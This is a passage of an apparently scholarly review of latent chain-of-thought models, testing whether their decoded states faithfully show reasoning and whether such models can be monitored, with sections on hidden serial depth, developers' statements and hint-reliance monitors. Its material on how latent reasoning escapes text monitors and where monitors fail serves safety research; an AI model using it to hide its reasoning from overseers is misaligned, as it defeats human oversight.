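*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off. The argument concerns how decisive a model is at each step and doesn't involve a decoding loss. Zou, Xiong and Liu wanted to explain why Coconut beats written reasoning on ProsQA but loses to it on GSM8k. Their central quantity, the Symbolic Index, is the probability p of the model's top choice at a step.

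A high p protects against small errors. The top choice leads the runner-up by at least log(p/(1 − p)) in the model's scores, and an error has to overcome that lead to change the choice. But a high p also means that the model isn't exploring. Zou and colleagues measure this by the distance between the model's probabilities and an even choice among B valid options, which is at least:

−log B − (1/B) × [log p + (B − 1) log((1 − p)/(B − 1))]

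With Carmen's two possible first steps, B = 2 and both formulas are exact:

| Probability of the likelier first step | Lead over the other step | Distance from an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.61 |

(This distance formula comes from their proof. The theorem itself prints a different one, which fails for larger B. With ten options and p = 0.5, it says the distance is at least 0.51, but it can be as low as 0.37.)

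The second half of the theory is about how errors build up. Writing a token discards any small error that didn't change which token the model chose, whereas a latent state carries that error into the next step. If each step adds a random error of the same size and can stretch earlier errors by a factor of at most L, then after M steps the expected squared error is at most (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²) times that of one step. For six latent states, this bound is 2.6 times the one-step error at L = 0.8, 6 times at L = 1 and 18 times at L = 1.2.

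There is a real tension, because a model cannot be both certain of one step and evenly divided between two. But the claim that written reasoning must commit to one step while latent reasoning keeps alternatives open depends on much stronger assumptions. Zou and colleagues assume that written reasoning puts nearly all its probability on one option, and their theory covers only a single written chain. Sampling several chains, as Cui and colleagues did, is an obvious way to explore alternatives in text.

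Their guarantee that latent reasoning keeps exploring also depends on an assumption that can fail. They argue that Coconut's training stops p, the top option's probability, from reaching 1, and then assume that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, p is only 0.5, but the third option is no longer being considered and the distance from an even choice is infinite.

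The experiments offer limited support. The published plots of p cover only one problem per dataset. The value of p stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 on a GSM8k problem about selling duck eggs, and below 0.6 on a ProsQA puzzle. A low p doesn't necessarily mean that the model is representing several solutions. On Carmen's problem, state 1 of the Coconut model had both 3 and 10 near the top of its list, and these are two parts of the same step.

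If the theory is right, a decoding loss that made states more decisive would help on arithmetic and hurt on search problems. It wouldn't provide the error correction that written text does, because SIM-CoT's decoded steps are never fed back into the reasoning loop. A system that decodes each vector and re-encodes the sentence, like the one Hwang and colleagues tested, does get that correction.

### Do trained models hold several candidates at all?

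Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for alternatives in three kinds of model and found them in only one.

The first kind had no latent training. The researchers ran soft thinking, which feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings, on QwQ-32B, a much larger model than most in this field. Every 50 steps, they compared the hidden states produced by the average with those produced by its most likely token alone. The two were almost identical, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996. One reason is that the weights were nearly always concentrated on one token. When several tokens did share the weight, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, which have little to do with competing solutions.

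The second kind was pretrained models, from GPT-2 up to 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA. Removing the latent states lowered accuracy by at most one point. In GPT-2's states, the final answer was the leading concept from start to finish, with no sign of a search. A decoding loss can't remove alternatives from states like these, though it might change how the model uses the states.

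Only the third kind, small models trained from scratch, showed several candidates. Their states gave most weight to the correct next concept and a substantial share to its neighbors on wrong branches. The same was true when the models first learned to write out the correct path, though their states then favored the correct concept slightly more. Like the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, this suggests that learning one written path doesn't eliminate the others.

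These models also depended on their latent states. Without them, the two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. That drop overstates how much the states contribute to reasoning, because guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The model must often have given neither answer, perhaps because it had little training in answering without latent states.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that ordinary pretraining causes the difference, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. They fed Pythia-1B, a small language model, equal mixtures of several tokens. The mixture survived the early layers but collapsed towards a single prediction in the last ones. It didn't collapse in a copy with random weights, and the collapse grew stronger across versions of Pythia saved during pretraining.

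The width of each state, or how many numbers it holds, also matters. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and 768 numbers per state scored 96.0%, while the one with twelve layers and 320 numbers per state scored 72.4%. No model with 64 or fewer numbers per state scored above 68.3%. These results fit the construction by Zhu and colleagues, which reserves three blocks of each state, each at least as wide as the vocabulary. These puzzles use 40 tokens, so the construction needs at least 120 numbers per state, although a trained model could fit the same information into fewer.

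All of these tests detect candidates only as vocabulary tokens, so they could miss alternatives that a state holds in some other form. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel search would probably involve whole strategies, which no single token represents.

The two-layer models trained from scratch are the best place to test a decoding loss directly, because their states put weight on alternative branches. One could train them with and without a decoder that must recover the correct concept from each state, and compare the weight left on the other branches and the accuracy on puzzles with many dead ends. For arithmetic, one could train SIM-CoT on problems like Carmen's, once with a fixed order of steps and once with the order shuffled. If the loss works as the formula above suggests, the decoder should give both orders a fair probability only in the shuffled version.

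## Do the decoded steps show how the model reached its answer?

The decoded steps don't reliably show how the model reached its answer. A decoder can write out a correct solution that played no part in the model's answer, even when the two agree. On arithmetic, the latent states affect the answer, and in one CODI model the stored intermediate results affect it in the way the decoded steps suggest. On logic puzzles, most models give the same answers without their latent states. All this evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and few of the tests cover models trained with a decoding loss.

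### A correct solution next to a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues give an example from SELR. The problem asks how long Tom's ship takes to return at 6 miles per hour after sailing out at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM. The model decodes its latent states into the correct steps, 4−1=3, 3×10=30 and 30/6=5, but it answers 2.

The decoding pass doesn't receive the question, so the 4, 1, 10 and 6 almost certainly came from the states. The 3, 30 and 5 may not have, because the decoder can do the arithmetic itself as it writes. The states might therefore hold little more than a compressed copy of the question. In that case, the decoder could solve the question by writing out the steps, while the answering pass, which can't write them out, gets it wrong.

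Another possible explanation is that the states hold the whole solution but the model answers through a shortcut from the question. Or the model might use the 30 from its states and then divide it incorrectly, in which case the decoded steps would be faithful until the last one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decoded chain isn't the true path to the answer, but the mismatch alone doesn't show where the model's computation first differed from that chain.

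If the model had answered 5, all but the last of these explanations would still be possible, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the steps.

SIM-CoT's decoder is less able to solve the problem itself because it receives one state at a time and would need to get both the 30 and the 6 from the third state.

### What SELR's consistency scores measure

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well SELR's decoded text agreed with the model's final answer on held-out questions about images.

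| Version of SELR | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 0.448 | 0.491 | 0.262 |
| Two-stage, equal chances | 0.468 | 0.512 | 0.272 |
| Two-stage, doubling chances | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.240 |

A faithful account of a wrong answer should contain the mistake that led to it, so a faithful decoder would score well on both correct and incorrect answers. The researchers instead take the gap between the two scores as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning, and the version they call the most faithful has the lowest score on incorrect answers.

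The gap could also appear if the decoded text had no connection to the model's answer. Suppose, treating the score as a frequency, that the text points to the right answer 53% of the time, whether or not the model gets the question right. When the model is right, the text and the answer agree 53% of the time. When the model is wrong, they agree only if the text is also wrong, which happens 47% of the time, and points to the same wrong answer. If half of the wrong texts point to that answer, the agreement is about 24%. These two rates match the scores in the last row. Training pushes both the text and the answer towards the same reference solution, so they will often agree for that reason alone.

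SELR also scored higher than Heima on MathVista, 0.210 to 0.167, though both scores are low. Zhao and colleagues credit the shared weights, since the same model reasons and explains. Some of the lead may come from SELR's higher accuracy on that benchmark, because correct answers get higher scores.

The paper is more careful when it discusses its limits. It says that "self-explainable" means that the states can be decoded and carry some signal of faithfulness, and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is transparent. Several groups have altered latent states directly, so the paper is too pessimistic when it says that the usual faithfulness tests, which alter the prompt or the written steps, have no direct counterpart for latent states.

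Ouali and colleagues used a more demanding test than agreement. They paired questions with edited versions in which an intermediate value changes. For Carmen, raising the time per crossword from 10 minutes to 12 would change the first product from 30 to 36 and the answer from 70 to 76. Their decoded text usually contained the new value, and the model's answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the latent models they compared it with. The decoded explanation is therefore unlikely to be generic or memorized. But editing a question also changes the numbers that a shortcut would use, so the text and the answer could still change together without one depending on the other. To test whether the answer depends on the decoded steps, researchers have to change the states while keeping the question the same.

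### Adding noise to the states

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the basic operation for such tests, which is to replace the state at one step with a different vector, let the model continue, and see how this affects the answer. The crudest replacement is random noise, which Cui and colleagues added after the latent phase and before the answer, with a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension. On Llama 3.2 1B, the noise is about 100 times as long as a typical latent state, so almost nothing of the original vector remains.

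| Method | GSM8k, Llama 1B | With noise | GSM8k, GPT-2 | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97% | 20.61% | 34.09% | 3.79% |
| CODI | 55.57% | 27.45% | 43.59% | 8.87% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT's decoding loss | 56.03% | 10.08% | 42.23% | 7.05% |
| CoLaR | 25.23% | 3.32% | 18.44% | 2.84% |
| Written reasoning | 61.74% | 0.03% | 43.56% | 0.08% |

On Llama 1B, CODI kept about half of its accuracy and SIM-CoT less than a fifth. This suggests that the decoding loss made the model rely more on its states. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. On GPT-2, the difference is only 24 problems out of 1,319.

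Noise this large also does more than remove information. Llama 1B trained to answer immediately gets about 30% of these problems right. If the SIM-CoT model had only lost the information in its states and could still answer as well as that model, its accuracy should have stayed well above 10%. The written-reasoning model's 0.03% is even harder to explain as lost information. On ProsQA, where guessing gives 50%, noise reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.40%, so it must have stopped giving either of the possible answers. SIM-CoT's larger drop could therefore mean that it uses its states more, that strange inputs disrupt it more easily, or both.

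It's also unclear how many latent states Cui and colleagues added noise to. In their test of written reasoning, they changed only the last token before the answer, and they call the two tests the same intervention. If they changed only the last latent state, the model could still use the first five, and some of the remaining accuracy may have come from those states rather than from a shortcut.

On ProsQA, noise barely lowered the accuracy of most of the latent models. With Llama 1B, SIM-CoT fell from 100% to 97.60% and CODI from 100% to 99.60%. So a decoding loss doesn't force a model to use its latent states when it can answer the question in an easier way. CoLaR was the exception, falling from 98.20% to 60.92%.

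### Stopping the latent phase early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a gentler method, inserting the closing marker after zero to five latent states and comparing the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. For written reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table shows how much of its reasoning a model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing.

| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
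|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 4.0% |
| Written reasoning, Llama 1B | 90.6% | 74.7% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 37.7% | 0.7% |

On ProsQA, both Coconut models' answers were fixed before the first latent state, so any steps decoded from those states would describe, at best, a calculation that wasn't needed for the answer.

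On arithmetic, CODI on Llama 1B needed on average a little over two of its six states, so later states may have no effect on the answer. A decoder that writes a step for every state may therefore produce some steps that came too late to affect it. This doesn't necessarily mean the model took a shortcut. If the first two states held Carmen's 30 and 40, the model could do the addition as it wrote the answer. Results also varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the latent models on arithmetic.

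### Training one model to answer in three ways

A latent model usually trains on written solutions, and a model that answers immediately doesn't. When the latent model scores higher, the cause could be the extra training rather than the latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe controlled for this by training single models that could answer directly, after latent states or after written steps, depending on a control token. These are the results on arithmetic, with the accuracy of separately trained latent models for comparison:

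| Model | Direct answer | Latent states | Written steps | Separate latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 33.1% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 42.2% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 56.0% |

Latent states gave a six-point gain in one model and made little difference or hurt slightly in the others. In an earlier run of the same design with CODI on Llama 1B, the gain was 4.9 points.

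On ProsQA, the accuracy of direct and latent answers differed by no more than half a percentage point in each of the four models. GPT-2 scored 76.0% when trained only to answer directly, but 94.2% when answering directly after the three-way Coconut training. This is good evidence that the training, rather than the latent steps, improved accuracy on these puzzles.

The arithmetic results are less convincing, because learning three modes at once made the latent mode much worse. CODI's accuracy on Llama 1B fell from 56.0% to 33.7%. This model never learned to use its latent states well, so we can't tell from it how much a normal CODI model depends on them.

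### Missing states and misleading states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each latent state with the average state at that position across many problems. The average is fairly similar to a normal state but contains no information about the current question. This test, the noise test and a test that skips the latent phase give three measurements of how much CODI relies on its latent states for arithmetic. The accuracy without any change is in parentheses.

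| Change to the states | GPT-2 | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average states (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 10.7% (42.2%) | 31.0% (56.0%) |
| Heavy noise (Cui and colleagues) | 8.9% (43.6%) | 27.5% (55.6%) |
| No states (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*) | 25.6% (41.8%) | 23.5% (44.6%) |

Without useful latent states, CODI on Llama 1B gets roughly a quarter to a third of the problems right. A model trained to answer immediately does about as well, so the states seem to account for most of what CODI gains from reasoning.

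On GPT-2, replacing the states with average states lowered accuracy far more than removing them. The likely reason is that the model can reach an answer another way when the states are missing, but uses them when they are present, even if they are wrong. If so, the accuracy that remains after removing the states overstates how often the model ignores them in normal use. The comparison isn't exact because the GPT-2 models in the last row come from different training runs than those in the other two rows.

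With average states, no model's accuracy on ProsQA changed by more than 0.2 points. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* similarly describes Coconut's latent tokens as placeholders because changing them had little effect on the output. That description fits logic puzzles much better than arithmetic.

### Decodable values without a latent loop

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues tested whether decodable values are a sign of latent reasoning. Their main control was a GPT-2 model like Hao and colleagues' pause-token version of Coconut, with the same training schedule but no loop. They projected the hidden states at the pause tokens onto the vocabulary, did the same for CODI, and counted how often the top token matched an intermediate result from the written solution.

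The control had more matches overall than CODI but answered 26.4% of the problems correctly, compared with 41.8% for CODI. An ordinary written-reasoning model also produced some matches when it was forced to run through latent positions it had never trained on. In every model, the order of the states matched the order of the written steps much less closely in later steps.

So intermediate results can appear without the loop that supposedly computes them, and more of them doesn't mean better answers. This makes a projected 30 weaker evidence that the model worked through Carmen's first step in its loop. The same goes for the whole solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered.

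The control doesn't show that CODI's values are unused, though, because the control's own values may also contribute to its answers, just less effectively. The control's accuracy fell to 21.4% without the pause tokens, and in the Llama 1B version it fell from 26.8% to 3.9%. The control also differs from CODI in its whole training method, so the loop isn't the only possible reason for the difference in accuracy.

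Tests that remove the latent states are easy to misread. When Aswal and colleagues removed them from another of their models, a GPT-2 Coconut model whose training sometimes mixed in other stages of the schedule, its accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.1%. This is more likely because the model went back to reasoning in text than because the states were harmful. The mixed schedule probably preserved its ability to write full solutions. The Coconut model that Cui and colleagues trained on mixed stages also went back to reasoning in text when they shortened its latent phase.

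### Tracing which positions affect the answer

Aswal and colleagues then used causal tracing, which copies parts of one run into another. For Carmen's problem, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on Carmen's problem and save its internal activations. It answers 70.
2. Run it on a partner problem with a different answer, say 18.
3. Run the partner problem again, but at one layer and position insert the activation saved from Carmen's run.
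4. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the partner's answer back towards Carmen's.

The score compares two distances from the original predictions, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence:

recovery = 1 − (distance after the insertion)/(distance before the insertion)

If the distance falls from 5 to 1, the recovery is 0.8. A recovery of 1 means the insertion fully restored the original predictions, 0 means it left the distance unchanged, and a negative value means it increased the distance.

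On ProsQA, inserting latent states restored almost nothing, while inserting the activations at the question's positions restored a lot. On arithmetic, inserting a single latent state had a small effect, but inserting all of them moved GPT-2 strongly towards the original answer with both Coconut and CODI, even though the rest of the input still came from the partner problem. On Llama 1B, inserting all of them had the same effect with CODI but not with Coconut.

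This is solid evidence that CODI's arithmetic answers depend on information in its states, but it doesn't show that this information is the numbers in the decoded steps. The test would give the same result if the states carried the final answer, the question's numbers or something with no simple description.

Most of the influence on the answer also seems to come from a small part of each state. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in which small changes most affected the answer loss. In CODI on GPT-2, an average of 36 of the 768 directions accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. Removing them lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

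A decoder could therefore recover a perfect solution from directions that barely influence the answer. One could test this by removing the influential directions from a SIM-CoT state and checking whether its decoder still outputs the same step. If it does, the step must be recoverable from parts of the state that barely affect the answer.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent states are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and that decodability can't establish how a model reasons without matched controls and causal tests. They add that stronger supervision can make a model depend more on its latent states without making the reasoning faithful. This distinction applies to the noise results for SIM-CoT, which concern how much the states matter, not whether the decoded steps describe what the states do.

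### Swapping one stored value for another

The best evidence that a CODI model uses its intermediate results comes from patching experiments on Llama 3.2 1B. Dilgren and Wiegreffe drew on these experiments in designing their own method. The experiments used 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3+5=8, 8×2=16 and 8+16=24. Projection showed the 8 at the third latent state and the 16 at the fifth.

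They replaced each of these states with an average from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell markedly when they had a different one. Neither replacement made much difference at the other positions.

They also checked whether the model's new answer matched the swapped-in value. If the fifth state now stands for 20 instead of 16, a model that uses it should answer 8+20=28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than after a swap with a random vector, so the swap was changing the calculation in the expected way and not just disrupting it. In most cases, though, the model didn't give the predicted answer, perhaps because the question still pointed to the original one.

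To remove that influence, the researchers obscured the specific numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over many versions of the template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. States taken from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, and states with different values didn't help.

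That comes much closer to showing faithfulness than any agreement score does. On these problems, the model uses the values that a person would read from its states. The gap between 20% and 55% suggests that it also relies heavily on the question. The problems are unusually regular, with small numbers and exactly two intermediate results, so it's uncertain how far this finding extends, even within GSM8k.

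This CODI model was trained without a decoding loss. The same experiment on SIM-CoT would test its decoder directly. It would replace Carmen's first state with one that decodes to 10×5=50 and check whether the answer changes from 70 to 90. No one seems to have published this experiment for SIM-CoT or SELR.

### Steering the states

Chang, Bai and colleagues tested their edits on Coconut and CODI models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, a small edit that pushed an early state in a direction that favored the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers. Early states can therefore influence the answer, but the test doesn't show that their readable content does, because the researchers chose the direction for its effect on the answer.

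They also moved whole sequences of states from one problem to another and describe the result as transferring a reasoning plan. But only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they did the same with written steps. They report that 48.3% of the latent transplants went toward the other problem's answer, but don't make clear what this is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the changed answers, only about 1.2% of all transplants worked as intended. If it is a percentage of all transplants, it is about what chance would give.

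Their edits improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in every reported comparison, across five kinds of edit, three base models and four datasets. One kind moves an early state towards the last latent state of the most similar training problem. Another moves the latent states towards the written-step states that their linear map predicts. The latter raised CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 62.1% to 63.5% with Qwen3-8B.

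Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but chance does not explain gains in all 120 cases. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers may have tuned the strength of the edits on the test problems. The paper says they used a validation set, but the validation scores it lists for Coconut on Qwen3-8B are identical to the test scores. The other models and datasets also improved with the same settings, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

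The linear map is the most relevant edit for decodability, because it moves the states closer to the model's own representation of written reasoning. It raised GSM8k scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Chang, Bai and colleagues don't report the effect of a random edit of the same size. That comparison matters because when Aswal and colleagues amplified parts of the states on arithmetic problems, random directions changed answers about as often as the influential ones.

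## Are models with decodable states easier to monitor?

In the most direct test so far, Ferreira and colleagues found that a decoding loss didn't make a latent model easier to monitor. On arithmetic, monitors could detect reliance on a hint about equally well in CODI and in SIM-CoT, which adds the decoding loss. Plain vocabulary projection also gave monitors more useful text than SIM-CoT's trained decoder did. The most consistent monitor used the model's internal activations while the model wrote its answer, rather than decoded text. These results come from a 1-billion-parameter model and short questions.

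Monitoring means predicting, from what a model writes, does or computes, whether it has done something its overseers care about. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which this is possible, and lists mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things to detect. A decoded step that plays no part in the answer is still useful to a monitor if it reliably appears when the model misbehaves, so monitoring doesn't require faithful reasoning.

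### Why safety researchers value written reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a harmful plan with many steps should leave traces in the text a model writes, because the model uses that text as working memory. A standard language model can do only so much in one pass through its layers, so for longer reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back in. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that models have trouble keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to leave it out.

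OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those limited to actions and final outputs, and that longer chains were easier to monitor.

A latent loop weakens the working-memory argument because vectors can carry the intermediate results instead. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* estimates how much computation a model can do in sequence without passing through text. For one pass through a standard model, the estimate is roughly:

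depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values in a hidden state, and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and room for 1,024 tokens, which gives 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. A longer chain of thought doesn't raise this figure, because every pass ends in text, but each latent step does, so six Coconut steps give about 4,800.

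According to Redwood Research, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. The same calculation for LaTER's 41 latent steps on Qwen3-14B (40 layers, a width of 5,120 and a context window of 32,768 tokens) gives about 138,000. SIM-CoT's decoder doesn't lower the figure, because its text never goes back into the loop.

Redwood's researchers also worry about training through the states, because the gradient of the answer loss can move each state towards whatever helps the later computation, even if people can't understand the result. A decoding loss counteracts this, but the answer loss still acts on the same states.

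Latent reasoning might not displace written reasoning. In a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), nostalgebraist points out that developers could spend the extra capacity on harder problems and have the model write as much as before. Arike replies that, among models of similar ability, the one that can do the least without writing is the safest, because it has less room to form a deceptive plan out of sight. Arike also asks, for each new latent design, whether a small decoder could mirror the model's reasoning in English, and SIM-CoT has such a decoder.

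### What developers have said

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The recommendation does not commit those companies to doing so.

The advice became a practical question in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra would make less of the model's thinking visible. Hashim (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, which gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

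A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. In the main design that Arike reviews, this adds hidden computation on each token, but the model can't build an arbitrarily long hidden chain across tokens the way Coconut can. OpenAI hasn't published the details of Astra's version.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model uses recurrence. In the 2025 paper, Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers to report changes like this, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A factor of two suggests that Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning, but it isn't negligible. Redwood Research equates a doubling of depth through looping with years of growth in ordinary models.

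OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" and adds that OpenAI needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this passage and criticizes it for not naming the limit.

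OpenAI staff attribute the decline mainly to greater capability, not to the architecture. Redwood's researchers consider the cause unclear and think greater depth could be a significant part of it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without written steps. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they get more intelligent.

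OpenAI therefore seems to intend to limit hidden reasoning but not rule it out. Korbak went further while he still worked at OpenAI, calling for leading developers to commit to never training a frontier recurrent model.

Anthropic's and Google's positions on latent reasoning are less clear. draganover (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, but those discussions concern how they oversee models, not whether they will adopt latent reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers proposed the measure of hidden depth that Redwood adapted.

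Results from outside testing are consistent with OpenAI's. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Did the hint change the answer?

If latent reasoning does spread, overseers will need another way to monitor it, and decoded states are an obvious candidate. Ferreira and colleagues tested them by adding a sentence to each question in which the user suggests an answer. For Carmen's problem, the user would say that they think it is 70. The monitor has to detect whether this changed the model's answer to 70. The correct label comes from running the model twice:

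| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Did the model rely on the hint? |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70 | yes |
| 70 | 70 | no |
| 65 | 65 | no |
| 65 | 80 | no |

The monitor gets only the run with the hint. If the answer is 70, it has to judge whether the model would have reached 70 without the hint. The test uses correct hints because with a wrong one, such as 82, a monitor could just check whether the answer matched the hint, since the model would almost never give that answer otherwise.

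At first, the monitors had little to detect in the latent models. Adding the correct answer to arithmetic questions as a hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7% and SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%, perhaps because the models treated the extra number as part of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every model further on a mixture of questions with and without hints. In the arithmetic mixture, 80% of the questions had a correct hint. Afterwards, both latent models answered correctly more than 93% of the time with the hint, and their accuracy without it barely changed.

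The researchers saved a copy of each model whenever its reliance on hints had grown by more than three percentage points, so they could test monitors on models that rarely used hints as well as models that often did. They repeated the process with three random seeds.

SIM-CoT kept its decoding loss during this extra training. The loss presumably still rewarded states that decode into the standard solution, even when the model could copy the answer from the hint. That would tend to hide the behavior the monitor was meant to detect.

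### The monitors and their score

The comparison covers four kinds of model, all built on Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its reasoning, CODI and SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues applied several monitors to them:

- A simple rule flags every answer that matches the hint.
- An off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, judges the written reasoning.
- A language model trained for this task reads the question, the hint and the model's output. For latent models, the output can also include the ten top tokens from vocabulary projection at each state or, for SIM-CoT, the decoder's text.
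- A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the internal activations at the tokens of the answer.

The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen answer that relied on the hint higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Suppose two answers that relied on the hint score 0.9 and 0.4, and two that didn't score 0.6 and 0.2. The monitor ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

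Ferreira and colleagues trained the monitors on arithmetic problems and ECQA's commonsense questions, then tested them on GSM8k, ECQA and two less familiar sets, SVAMP and SIQA (questions about social situations). The table shows averages over the saved copies. The GSM8k and ECQA scores come from subtracting the published changes from the published SVAMP and SIQA scores, so rounding could shift them by about 0.01.

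| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | projected tokens and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
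| CODI | activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | projected tokens and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | decoder's text and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

### How monitors detected the hint

The probes scored 0.90 or 0.91 on GSM8k for all four kinds of model, so the activations seem to hold about the same amount of evidence regardless of how the model reasons. The probes relied mostly on the answer token, not on the latent states. The probes were less consistent on commonsense questions, and SIM-CoT's probe did little better than guessing on SIQA.

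Monitors also did surprisingly well without seeing any reasoning. For the model that answers immediately, a monitor that received only the question, the hint and the answer scored 0.87 on GSM8k. It had probably learned which problems are too hard for that model. If the model answers a hard problem correctly when given a hint, the hint is probably the reason. So a high score doesn't by itself show that a monitor found anything in the model's reasoning.

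Written reasoning helped on arithmetic because the steps often contradicted the answer. In one example, the last step gives 80 but the model answers 60. Among answers that relied on the hint, 79% disagreed with the last step, compared with 4% of the others. A rule that flags only this mismatch would score about (1 + 0.79 − 0.04)/2 = 0.88, the same as Qwen3-14B's score.

On ECQA, the model could more easily write a plausible argument for whatever answer the hint suggested. Only 26% of the answers that relied on the hint had a visible mismatch, compared with 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from random questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

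For the latent models on GSM8k, adding the projected tokens raised the monitor's score from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. On ECQA, the projected tokens added nothing to what the monitor could infer from the answer, and its score with written reasoning was even lower. The remaining gap, at least for CODI, was between the text monitors, which scored 0.77 or 0.78, and the activation probe, which scored 0.91.

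### What the decoding loss added

On GSM8k, the monitor's score was only 0.02 higher when it read the output of SIM-CoT's decoder than when it read the answer alone. Projection from the same states improved the score by 0.08, and projection from CODI, which has no decoding loss, worked equally well. On SVAMP, the monitor did worse with the decoder's text (0.74) than with just the answer (0.78).

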